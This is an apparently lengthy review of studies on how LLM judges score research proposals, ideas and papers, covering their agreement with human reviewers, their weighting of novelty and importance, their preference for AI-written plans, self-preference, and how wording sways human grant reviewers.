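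Baig and colleagues then asked five of the models to compare the two proposals in each pair on importance, tractability and novelty, with a separate prompt for each attribute. Importance meant how much the results would matter for making advanced AI safer. Tractability meant how likely a competent two-person team was to finish the project within the program's limits. Novelty meant how new the idea was relative to the existing literature. The table shows how these ratings correlated with the model's own choices and with the researchers' choices. Each range covers Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

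| Attribute, as rated by the model | Correlation with the model's choice | Correlation with the researchers' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models tended to choose the less tractable proposal, consistent with the common complaint, but the researchers did so to about the same degree. Perhaps the easier projects were also less ambitious, and both groups preferred ambition.

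The novelty result contradicts the complaint that model judges reward novelty over feasibility. The researchers tended to choose the proposals that the models rated as more novel, while the models' own choices had little to do with novelty. Claude Opus 5 was right about 51% of the time and might have done better by always picking the proposal it considered more novel.

Perceived importance is the only attribute that seems to influence the models' choices too much. Their choices closely followed their own ratings of importance, but those ratings only weakly predicted the researchers' preferences. The models may give importance too much weight, or they may weigh it correctly but misjudge which project matters more. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers didn't rate importance separately. A model may also rate a proposal as important because it already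 prefers it, which would inflate the correlation between its ratings and its choices.

The sample is also small, with 92 pairs drawn from only 50 proposals, so a correlation below about 0.2 is hard to distinguish from zero. All the proposals were AI-written, and AI-written plans are often weak on feasibility, so the pairs may have included few highly feasible plans.

Apart from excitement, the models were also drawn to how well a proposal answered its motivating question, which the instructions told raters not to focus on. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to such a question, for example how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. In the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, the models based 42% of their justifications mainly on fit with the question, compared with 5% in the other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the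 five models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points on average. That is only about three pairs per model, and at least one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse without the question.

Thorne and colleagues found a similar tendency in the grant reviews, where the LLM reviewers often raised detailed points of compliance, such as data governance, while experienced reviewers gave broader assessments. Both results suggest that checking a text against a stated requirement is easier for LLM judges than weighing its merits. Applicants could try to exploit this by echoing the language of the call without changing their plan, but neither experiment tested whether that works.

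### Does sounding novel pay?

Some researchers have compared judges' novelty ratings with evidence from outside the text. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used later publications. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics, 100 of them with the help of a search through papers published before June 2023. Jiang looked for similar papers from the following 30 months and scored each idea by its most successful match, based on citations and whether the paper appeared at a top conference. An idea with no close match scored zero. Qwen3-32B then judged the same ideas on a ten-point scale.

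Among the ideas written with a literature search, those the judge rated as more novel tended to have less later impact (rank correlation −0.29), while those it rated as more feasible tended to have more (0.25). The judge's predictions of impact also correlated negatively with later impact (−0.22). Among the other 100 ideas, none of these correlations was distinguishable from zero. Jiang concludes that LLMs overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

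Jiang's measure of impact makes part of this result almost inevitable. An idea scores well if it resembles papers that other people soon published, and a truly unusual idea is less likely to resemble any. Even a perfect judge of novelty could therefore show a negative correlation. Jiang acknowledges this conformity bias but considers it acceptable. The design also has a data leak, because Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. One of the most successful matches, an image-generation method called IP-Adapter, came out during that overlap, in August 2023.

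The judge's overall scores give little support to the common complaint that judges reward novelty and importance over feasibility. The judge rated ideas written without a search higher than search-based ideas for novelty (7.11 against 6.68) and expected impact (8.17 against 7.87), but lower for feasibility (7.09 against 7.68). A judge that favored novelty and impact over feasibility should have scored the ideas written without a search higher overall, but the two groups scored almost the same (7.40 and 7.44). The judge also didn't score the search-based ideas clearly higher overall, though they did much better later.

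Jiang also counts 60 "overhyped" ideas, which scored well with the judge and poorly on later impact, and describes them as grand but vague. One of them, a game-theoretic framework for AI alignment, received 8 out of 10 and matched no later paper. About 58 ideas would have landed in this category by chance if the judge's scores were unrelated to later impact, so the count isn't evidence that the judge favors overhyped ideas.

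In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) found that LLM judges avoid both ends of the novelty scale: they rarely call an idea completely unoriginal and hesitate to call one highly novel. The judges' written reasons closely resembled those of human experts, but their scores differed considerably from the experts' scores.

LLM judges disagree with experts most clearly about research questions, which are shorter than proposals and contain no method. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, used LLMs to reconstruct 1,434 questions pursued in 746 computer science papers. Six models then read the main background papers for each question and proposed five alternatives. In 50 of these cases, two experts and two LLM judges compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and decided which was less obvious.

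| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

GPT-5.5 had an advantage because the highest of five noisy scores will usually beat a single score. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, GPT-5.5 would win five times out of six (83%). Gemini's 82% therefore doesn't prove that it prefers AI-written questions. But this advantage can't explain the experts' verdicts. If the LLM judges and the experts had applied the same criteria, choosing the best of five should have helped GPT-5.5 with the experts too. A simple preference for machine wording doesn't easily explain the gap either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had also worded the authors' questions.

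The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow, often little more than a small change to a background paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected this when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked it directly to rate how closely each question stuck to a single source, from 0 (broadest) to 3 (narrowest). The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while even the broadest of each model's five questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.55. But Gemini didn't mark the questions down for narrowness when it judged their novelty.

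## Why do AI judges score AI-written proposals higher?

In the most direct test so far, two AI judges gave AI-written research plans almost one point more out of five than human-written ones, while human reviewers scored the two kinds equally. The judges seem to prefer AI writing in general, with little sign that each favors its own model's text. AI-written plans also address a scoring rubric more fully. But the test included only eight human-written plans, and it couldn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the plan itself.

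### Eight projects planned by people and by AI

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI plans for the same eight projects. An expert supplied each project's title, background and goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan without AI, and mid-2025 models from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, such as GPT-4o, each wrote one from the same material. Every plan had up to five steps, each with an approximate duration. ChatGPT then corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans, so that mistakes wouldn't reveal who had written them.

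Four human reviewers, who all co-wrote the study, and two AI judges (Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5) scored the 32 anonymous plans from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Each cell of the table gives the average scores for the 24 AI-written plans and the 8 human-written plans, and the gap between them.

| Criterion | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.77 / 3.69 (+0.08) | 4.88 / 3.75 (+1.13) | 4.96 / 3.75 (+1.21) |
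| Suitable methods | 3.46 / 3.72 (−0.26) | 4.71 / 4.13 (+0.58) | 4.50 / 3.75 (+0.75) |
| Resources and tools | 3.55 / 3.38 (+0.17) | 4.34 / 3.13 (+1.21) | 4.38 / 3.25 (+1.13) |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | 3.24 / 3.31 (−0.07) | 3.96 / 3.38 (+0.58) | 3.80 / 3.13 (+0.67) |
| Average | 3.51 / 3.52 (−0.01) | 4.47 / 3.59 (+0.88) | 4.41 / 3.47 (+0.94) |

The AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers about the science in the AI plans, so a preference for tidiness may not be the main reason for their higher scores. Both judges did favor the AI plans most on clarity and on resources, but the human reviewers thought the AI plans had slightly worse methods. On that criterion, the two judges' score gaps between AI and human plans exceed the reviewers' gap by 0.84 and 1.01 points, nearly as much as the 1.04 and 1.13 points for clarity.

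Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement almost entirely to the AI plans, because human and AI judges both gave the human plans about 3.5. This holds only if both groups use the scale the same way. If the AI judges' baseline were a point higher for all plans, the same scores would mean that they rated the AI plans fairly and the human plans too low. Either way, a human applicant competing with AI-written plans would be at the same disadvantage.

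The AI judges preferred the AI plans on all eight projects. If they had no preference, they would choose the same side on all eight by chance about one time in 128. The human reviewers preferred the human plan on five projects and the AI plans on three.

The gap, meaning the AI plans' score minus the human plan's score, was widest where the human plan was thin. Human reviewers gave one such plan, for a project on gravitational waves, an average of only 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the gap, but much of this is arithmetic, because a low human score automatically widens the gap. The results also depend heavily on how much effort eight people put into a one-page exercise, and people applying for real funding would probably try harder.

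### Did the judges recognize AI writing?

The AI judges also had to classify each plan as AI-written or human-written, and both got all 32 right. The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. A judge that can identify a plan as AI-written might score it differently for that reason alone.

In another run, a version of the same OpenAI model, Codex 5.5 Pro, scored all the plans before it had to guess their authors. The gap stayed the same, at 4.51 to 3.50. This rules out the guessing task as the cause, but a judge could still recognize AI writing without being asked to.

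Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller judge, misidentified a third of the AI plans as human work, and its gap between AI and human scores was only 0.52 points. Recognizing a plan as AI-written may raise its score. Alternatively, a weaker model may notice fewer of the features that give AI writing away and fewer of those that earn points. Comparing Sonnet's scores for the 16 AI plans it recognized with those for the 8 it didn't would help decide between these explanations, although the 8 might also differ in quality.

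### Full papers with invented results

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found a similar preference in simulated peer review of full papers. They collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had an automated system write a competing paper from each one's keywords. DeepSeek-R1 generated the ideas, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text, and DeepSeek-R1 then acted as every reviewer. The AI paper won 66% of the pairs, the human paper won 26%, and the rest tied. The average scores were close, at 6.21 for the AI papers and 5.94 for the human ones out of 10, but many papers scored near the acceptance threshold of 6, so the simulation accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones.

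The AI papers had an unfair advantage because the system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. Real experiments often produce disappointing results, which predictions can avoid. A judge that sees only the finished paper has little chance of telling predicted results from real ones, so some of the AI papers' lead may come from unrealistically good results. That part of the lead wouldn't carry over to proposals.

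Li and colleagues then asked people to compare the 15 pairs where the judge had most favored the AI paper, by about 0.8 points on average. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They chose the human paper in 17 verdicts (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so the result doesn't establish that people prefer human papers.

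The result still counts against the judge, because if its scores tracked quality, people should have agreed with it most often on the pairs where its scores differed most. The human papers were also at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues had removed their figures and appendices to hide the papers' origin. However, three of the 13 annotators were co-authors, and six had never reviewed a paper.

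### How much of the lead is wording?

Li and colleagues also had an LLM polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the AI papers' 0.28-point lead over human papers in the main comparison, so AI wording might explain most of the lead.

The 0.25-point gain may be inflated, however. The polished papers started below the average for all the human papers, so noise alone would probably have raised their scores somewhat when they were scored again. In another part of the study, the system revised 22 AI papers that DeepSeek-R1 had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 then raised their average score by 0.30 points, while three judges that had played no part in selecting the papers raised it by only 0.19, 0.10 and 0.00. The difference suggests how large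 the selection effect can be, though DeepSeek-R1 may also have rewarded changes it had requested. Selection probably explains some of the gain from polishing, but it can't explain everything, because scores rose with the share of the text that the LLM had polished.

The AI papers were shorter than the human papers, averaging 4,615 words against 5,548, and had shorter sentences. Their Flesch-Kincaid grade was still higher (13.3 against 11.5), so they must have used longer words. Longer words were associated with higher ChatGPT scores in Kousha and Thelwall's abstracts. The AI papers also had a more varied vocabulary, with distinct words making up 43% of the text, compared with 26% in the human papers.

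That last measure is automatically higher in shorter texts, because as a text gets longer, words like "the" keep recurring and new words become rarer. But length explains only a little of the difference. If the average human paper were cut to the length of the average AI paper without losing any distinct words, its share would rise only from 26% to 31%.

It is much less clear whether judges reward these features. Li and colleagues report that varied vocabulary, long words and brevity all correlated with higher scores, but they calculated these correlations over the human and AI papers together. If AI papers score higher for any reason, every feature more common in AI papers will correlate with the score. Correlations within the human papers alone would be more informative.

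### Papers about risks and failures

Li and colleagues noticed that many of the low-scoring human papers were about bias, risks, attacks and limitations. They counted how many words in each abstract appeared on a list of negative terms. Human papers with more of these words tended to score lower, while AI papers with more of them tended to score higher. They conclude that the judge is biased against critical statements, particularly when an author frames them negatively.

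The evidence for this is weak. The list includes "gap", "challenging" and "sparsity", which appear in all kinds of papers. Papers that document a problem also often propose no new method, which reviewers can mark down. In one sample review of a paper on fairness, the simulated reviewers complained that the paper confirmed known biases and offered no new remedy.

About 5% of the human papers never reached the acceptance threshold, even after five rounds of revision. Li and colleagues argue that the judge undervalued these papers, but ICLR's human reviewers had scored them only about 5 out of 10, and ICLR accepted just one.

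If the effect is real, it could affect the scores of proposals that look for faults in existing methods. A test would need to change the framing without changing the study. For example, "We will test whether watering at noon harms seedlings" and "We will test whether watering at dawn helps seedlings" can describe the same tomato experiment.

### Does each judge favor its own model?

DeepSeek-R1 was scoring papers based on its own ideas, so self-preference is an obvious possible explanation for the higher scores. To test this, Li and colleagues had other judges score the papers on three of the ten topics. GPT-4o favored the AI papers by 0.18 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had contributed nothing to the papers, favored them most, by 0.35.

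The results for the physics plans were similar. Both AI judges scored ChatGPT's plans highest. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored them 0.50 points above Claude's plans, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored them 0.38 points above. The 0.12-point difference is in the direction we would expect if each judge favored plans from its own model family, but it is too small to mean much with eight projects.

A larger data set comes from outside peer review. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options were the same item, described once by a human and once by an LLM. For papers, the judge saw two abstracts and chose which paper belonged in a literature review. The LLMs chose the paper with GPT-4's abstract 78% of the time, and human assistants 61%. For products, the figures were 89% and 36%. The human figures are rough because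 only 13 people took part.

The same five models wrote and judged the texts, so it is possible to separate a shared taste from self-preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, did this with the equation

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij.

Here y_ij is how often judge j chose model i's text over the human text. μ is the overall average, a_i is the judges' shared preference for model i's writing, and b_j is judge j's general preference for AI writing. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is a model's extra preference for its own text. The remaining term, e_ij, is noise.

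For the abstracts, γ was −0.010. The models chose their own abstracts 60.5% of the time and other models' abstracts 61.5% of the time. Over all three kinds of item, γ was 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. An own-model preference of five percentage points would very probably have shown up in the data, but one of two or three points could have been missed. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the calculation uses public data. A more serious limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

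Other studies have found self-preference. In an early one that Żatuchin cites, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) linked models' preference for their own summaries to an ability to recognize them. Later results are mixed. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favored their own and nine favored the other model's. Awuni and colleagues (2026) excluded judges' scores for their own text and still found a preference of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points for models from the same family. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that strong judges often prefer their own answers to checkable questions because those answers are right, so some self-preference is deserved.

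The most recent evidence on research proposals comes from *IdeaScientist*, which had five judges score the output of several AI systems. It measured self-preference as how far a judge scored its own model family above the other judges' average, minus the judge's usual difference from that average. The subtraction keeps a generous judge from being counted as a biased one. By this measure, Qwen3.6-27B showed negligible self-preference, less than Claude Opus 4.8.

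This is reassuring about rankings of AI systems, but it isn't evidence about the score gap between human and AI authors, because people wrote none of the proposals. The measure also compares judges with one another, which cancels out any preference they share. If all five judges added a full point to every AI-written proposal, the measure would still be zero.

Most of the preference seems to be common to all the judges, so a funder would gain little by using a judge from a different company than the chatbot its applicants used.

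### Familiar text and familiar plans

One possible source of a shared taste is predictability. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and developers train them on much of the same text, so what one model writes may be easy for another to predict. The usual measure is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(w_k | w_1, …, w_{k−1})),

where N is the number of words and p is the probability that the judge's model gives to each word after reading the ones before it. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean more predictable text.

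Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, regardless of who wrote it. A judge with this bias would favor AI writing without recognizing it. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) notes that the models in the experiment with products, papers and films never saw author labels, so their choices need not reflect any recognition of AI authorship.

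Predictability would explain the shared preference well, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report perplexity. The varied vocabulary in the AI papers also counts slightly against this explanation, since varied wording is usually harder to predict. Measuring perplexity on the 32 physics plans would take little compute and would show whether the judges favored the more predictable plans among those by the same author.

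A judge may also score a proposal higher because its plan resembles the one the judge would have written. Two language models given the same title and goal may well propose similar steps. Such similarity could affect the results of an experiment that Żatuchin discusses, in which Tan and colleagues (2024) gave language models a question with two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. Żatuchin calculates an own-model preference of 0.148 for this experiment, far above the 0.019 for products, papers and films. But the model-written passage also contains the answer the model would give on its own, so the preference may be for the content and not the prose.

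In Sinhahajari and colleagues' study of research questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's questions, and wording doesn't easily explain why. This is another hint that judges may like AI-generated ideas for their content, in which case rewording proposals won't remove the preference.

### Plans that fill in the rubric

AI plans may also score well because they contain what the rubric asks for. When the AI judges explained how they had recognized the AI-written physics plans, several of the clues they cited resembled the rubric's descriptions of excellent work.

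| Sign of an AI author, according to the AI judges | What the rubric's top score requires |
|---|---|
| The same five-phase structure every time | Steps in coherent phases |
| Exhaustive lists of tools | Precise datasets, software, AI tools and computing needs |
| Schedules in round numbers of months | A realistic, well-paced timeline |
| A standard step for reducing risks | Clear treatment of risks and fallback plans |

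The signs of a human author were citations of particular papers, specific measurement values, unusual jargon and a cautious workflow, such as testing a method on simulations before using real data. The rubric has no criterion for citations or jargon. Judges may even mark down cautious plans, as they do hedging in full papers.

For one of the eight projects, on a theory of how the early universe expanded, the human plan describes an internship of 12 to 16 weeks. It specifies which equations to derive and which condition would show that the universe expands in the right way, but has no fallback if the approach fails. The AI plans for the same goal take 12, 15 and 20 months. The 20-month plan, from ChatGPT, reserves five months for reducing risks and publishing, and includes an alternative theory to try if the first proves unstable. A judge scoring each criterion has a reason to rate this plan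 higher for risk awareness. The human reviewers ranked the human plan above all three AI plans.

The AI writers didn't have unfair access to the rubric. Their prompt named the four criteria but left out the descriptions of each score. The human planners also knew the criteria and, according to one version of the paper by Liu and colleagues, had seen the full rubric. An LLM may just follow such a list more closely than a busy researcher does.

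The human reviewers used the same rubric and saw no overall difference, so the rubric alone can't produce the gap. The gap also requires a judge that gives credit for the presence of an item and little weight to its quality. The models in *TASTE* and the grant reviewers built by Thorne and colleagues similarly tended to check a text against stated requirements.

A fallback is part of a plan's substance, so a preference for complete plans isn't strictly a surface-feature bias. But some of the items that make a plan more complete are so generic that they hardly improve it. Adding "If any seedlings die, we will replace them" would give the tomato proposal a fallback, but a funder would learn almost nothing from it. An experimenter could add one such sentence for each criterion to the eight human physics plans and have the judges score them again. If the gap mostly closed, most of the AI plans'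 lead would have come from covering the rubric's criteria.

### Are the AI plans simply better?

The AI judges could be right that the AI-written plans are better. The human reviewers were not specialists in every topic and often disagreed with one another, and nobody carried out the 32 plans to see which would work. The reviewers' average gap of −0.01 comes from eight projects, so it is uncertain by roughly half a point in either direction. Somewhat better AI plans could therefore explain part of the judges' preference, but probably not a full point.

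People also liked AI writing in the experiment on abstracts, but less than the models did. In an earlier version of that work, Laurito and colleagues therefore called the result for papers inconclusive, because GPT-4 may write good abstracts. An abstract is also a sample of the paper's writing, so a reader may reasonably infer something from it. In the final version, the researchers count as bias only the models' extra preference compared with people's, which is 17 percentage points for GPT-4's abstracts.

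Evidence from real peer review is less favorable to AI-assisted writing. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to detect LLM assistance. When ICLR reviewers had no detected assistance, papers without detected assistance received an average score of 5.12, and papers with it received 4.15. Less experienced authors may use LLMs more, so the gap doesn't show that LLMs made the papers worse.

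The same data show how LLM-assisted reviews can appear to favor AI writing without doing so. These reviews scored papers written without LLM assistance 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. After controlling for paper quality, Sharma and colleagues found that the 0.38-point difference arose because LLM-assisted reviews are more lenient toward weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers are more often weak.

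Leniency of this kind can't explain the physics plans, though. A judge that scores weak work too generously narrows the gap between weak and strong plans, but doesn't rank the weak ones higher. The human reviewers also didn't think the AI plans were weaker. The conference data are different because a person chose most of the scores, even when an LLM helped write the review.

### How to separate the plan from its wording

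Comparing an AI plan with a human plan changes the author, the plan and the wording all at once. Crossing the plans with the wordings would separate the last two. With invented scores for two tomato proposals, the result might be:

| | In human wording | In AI wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human plan | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| AI plan | 6.3 | 6.7 |

The AI plan in AI wording scores 0.9 points higher than the human plan in human wording, with 0.4 points coming from the wording and 0.5 from the plan. If human reviewers scored the same four texts, their scores would show how much of the 0.5 points reflects a better plan.

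Liu and colleagues compared only the human plan in human wording with the AI plan in AI wording. The polishing in *LLM-REVal* comes closest to testing human content in AI wording, and its results suggest that wording accounts for a good part of the small lead AI papers had in that study.

The AI-written physics plans' lead of 0.9 points on a five-point scale is harder to explain by wording. It is equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale, whereas switching full papers from hedged to confident wording moved their average scores by less than 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Wording would have to matter far more in one-page plans than in papers to produce the whole gap, so the content of the AI plans, including how completely they address the rubric, probably accounts for much of it.

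## Are human reviewers swayed by the same wording?

Human reviewers respond to wording too. In the best experiment, economists rated papers higher after professional editing. Funded grant applications also contain slightly more promotional words than rejected ones. But people don't always react as LLM judges do, and nobody appears to have tested both on the same research proposals, reworded without changing their content, so it is unclear which is more biased.

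### Experiments on reviewers

*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) tested how better writing affects economists' ratings of papers, using 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Thirty economists then rated ten papers each, five original and five edited, without knowing about the editing.

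The edited papers scored 0.4 points higher for overall quality on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists' stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from about 59%. That increase was 11.1 percentage points for the worse-written half of the papers and 5.8 for the rest, though chance could explain the difference. The economists typically spent under five minutes on a paper, so the experiment resembles a first screening more than a full review.

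Some of the gain may be deserved. The editors rearranged introductions and made sure each abstract stated the question, the method and the findings, which a hurried reader might otherwise have missed. Their guidelines also included advice to remove hedges and use simple words. The result therefore fits LLM judges' penalty for hedging, but not ChatGPT's higher scores for abstracts with long words. The experiment can't show which changes mattered. Feld and colleagues also mention an experiment with the opposite result, in which Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers in 1980 and experts rated the better-written versions lower.

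In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) tested reactions to non-native English. One Chinese speaker translated four abstracts on language and communication into Chinese, and another translated them back. The researchers then corrected any changes to the science but kept unusual grammar, such as "development of the tone in bilingual child". Scholars rated the scientific quality of the abstracts on a five-point scale.

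The non-native versions of the abstracts received lower ratings than the standard versions (p = 0.048). Their odds of being rated above any given level were about a quarter as high, but the margin of error runs from a fourteenth as high to almost no difference. Only 37 people rated all four abstracts, and another 16 rated some. Because of a survey error, half of the participants saw only standard English, and only two of the abstracts appeared in both versions. For those two, the non-native versions again received lower ratings, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their results statistically inconclusive.

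Non-native wording in full papers didn't affect LLM judges' scores, but this doesn't show that they are fairer than people, because those papers, unlike these abstracts, were grammatical.

In a randomized experiment, 125 orthopedic surgeons with peer-review experience each rated the abstracts of ten published articles, with every abstract in one of four styles. They were most likely to recommend acceptance for the technical style and least likely for the promotional one, but style explained only 2.7% of the variation in their recommendations. A style one standard deviation better than average would raise a 20% chance of acceptance to about 25%. In contrast, assertive claims brought small gains with LLM judges, though that experiment used different texts and rewrites.

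### Promotional words in real grant applications

In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in 16,730 funded and rejected grant applications. The applications were to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and two US public funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). At the foundation, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for applications with the fewest promotional words to 21% for those with the most, after adjusting for the applicant's record, age and gender, the type of grant and several features of the text.

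Most applications differ much less than these extremes. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, looked at biomedical applications to the foundation and the NIH. Promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in applications the foundation funded and 0.98% in those it rejected, a difference of about one word in an application of average length. At the NIH, the shares were 0.93% and 0.89%, a difference of about three words because the applications were much longer.

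After adjustments, each additional percentage point of promotional language was associated with 47% higher odds of funding at the foundation. But the standard deviation between applications was only about 0.4 points, which corresponds to a rise in the success rate from the foundation's average of 17.4% to just under 20%. The applicants' past grants and publications explained far more.

Differences between the projects themselves, rather than the wording, could explain an association this small. The word list includes "international", "largest", "reproducible" and "interdisciplinary", which can be plain facts about a plan. When they are, removing them would change the substance of the proposal.

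Peng and colleagues argue that promotional words reflect real innovation, because applications that used more of them also cited more unusual combinations of earlier research. But novelty measured this way had no detectable link with funding, so it does little to explain why the more promotional applications were funded more often.

The researchers also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "revolutionary" with "different". An automated measure of positive sentiment fell for most applications, as expected when positive words are removed, but no reviewer scored the altered versions. In a separate analysis, sentiment no longer predicted funding once the researchers accounted for promotional words, which counts against the idea that positive tone itself sways reviewers.

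Other correlations are harder to connect with particular wording. *The effect of writing style on success in grant applications* (2022) finds that style explains a moderate share of the variation in reviewers' scores. Route Fifty's *Text analysis of thousands of grant abstracts shows that writing style matters* (2019) reports that, among NSF grants, simpler abstracts that read like a story tended to go with larger awards. Those data contain no rejected applications, so they can't show whether a simple style helps an applicant win.

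### AI-assisted applications at the NIH and NSF

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, examined whether signs of AI writing are related to funding. They obtained about 5,700 confidential applications, including rejected ones, from two US research universities, and about 131,000 public award abstracts. The grants had start dates from 2021 to 2025.

To estimate AI use, they compared abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. Words such as "crucial" and "pivotal" were more common in the rewrites, and words such as "work" and "develop" in the originals. They then treated each abstract as a mixture,

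D = (1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the pattern of words in human sentences, Q is the pattern in AI-modified sentences, and α is the share of AI-modified sentences. Suppose "crucial" occurs in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI-modified ones. If it occurs in 2% of the sentences in a large collection, α is 0.25, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The real calculation combines many words, but a single abstract has few sentences, so its estimate is rough.

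Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and the other with an α of around 10% to 15%.

Abstracts with more AI involvement also resembled the agency's recent grants more closely. Qian and colleagues ranked abstracts by distinctiveness, defined as their average distance in meaning from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points for NSF awards and four for NIH awards. AI rewording alone barely changes this measure, so the projects themselves probably differed. However, the link was not statistically significant when the AI-modified text came from Gemini instead of GPT-3.5.

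Times Higher Education's headline, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), presents this association as causal, but Qian and colleagues avoid that claim because researchers may use AI more when they propose conventional projects.

The table shows how the chance of funding changed with each additional 10 percentage points of AI-modified text, calculated from the published estimates. The margins are 95% intervals.

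| Comparison | NIH, percentage points | NSF, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | +0.4 ± 1.1 | +0.3 ± 1.3 |
| Adjusted for year and field | +0.6 ± 1.2 | −0.1 ± 1.4 |
| Also comparing each investigator's own applications | +1.9 ± 1.0 | +0.2 ± 1.8 |

The NIH advantage appears only in the last row, where it is about four percentage points between low and high AI involvement. Comparing investigators with themselves is the better method in principle, because it removes lasting differences in ability and writing style. But this calculation counts an application once for each of its investigators and fields. The margin of error is also calculated as if entries for different investigators were independent, even when they belong to the same application, so the true margin is probably wider.

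The difference between the agencies is also uncertain. The NSF sample is small, and its margin of error includes the NIH estimate. If AI use had the same relationship with funding at both agencies, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in nine.

As far as Qian knows, people reviewed the applications at both agencies. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says the team can only speculate about why NIH reviewers favored AI-assisted abstracts. Reviewers may prefer safe, workable projects, and AI may help applicants follow a familiar template. Investigators may also use AI more on applications that already fit the agency's priorities. The team estimated AI use from the abstracts alone, but wording elsewhere in an application could also affect reviewers.

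If polished writing had helped weak projects win funding, funded projects with AI-assisted abstracts should have produced less. At the NIH, projects with high AI involvement instead produced about 5% more publications than those with low involvement, although there was no clear increase in highly cited ones. This is only a rough check, because researchers who use AI for applications may also use it to write papers faster.

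*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) covers AI-typical wording in a larger data set of 221,425 abstracts from the NIH, the NSF and UKRI. All of the abstracts belonged to funded grants, so the data can't show whether such wording is related to success.

### Did LLM judges learn their preferences from people?

Developers train language models on human writing, including published papers and public records of funded projects, and often tune them with human ratings. If reviewers and raters favor polished or confident text, a model could learn to favor it too. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it for LLM judges of research proposals. A test would give people and LLM judges the same rewritten proposals and check whether the same features raise both groups' scores.

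Human preferences probably can't explain all of the AI judges' biases. The AI judges of the physics plans scored AI-written plans higher, while the human reviewers saw no overall difference. Hedges made some LLM judges reject correct short answers but had almost no effect on people's accuracy.

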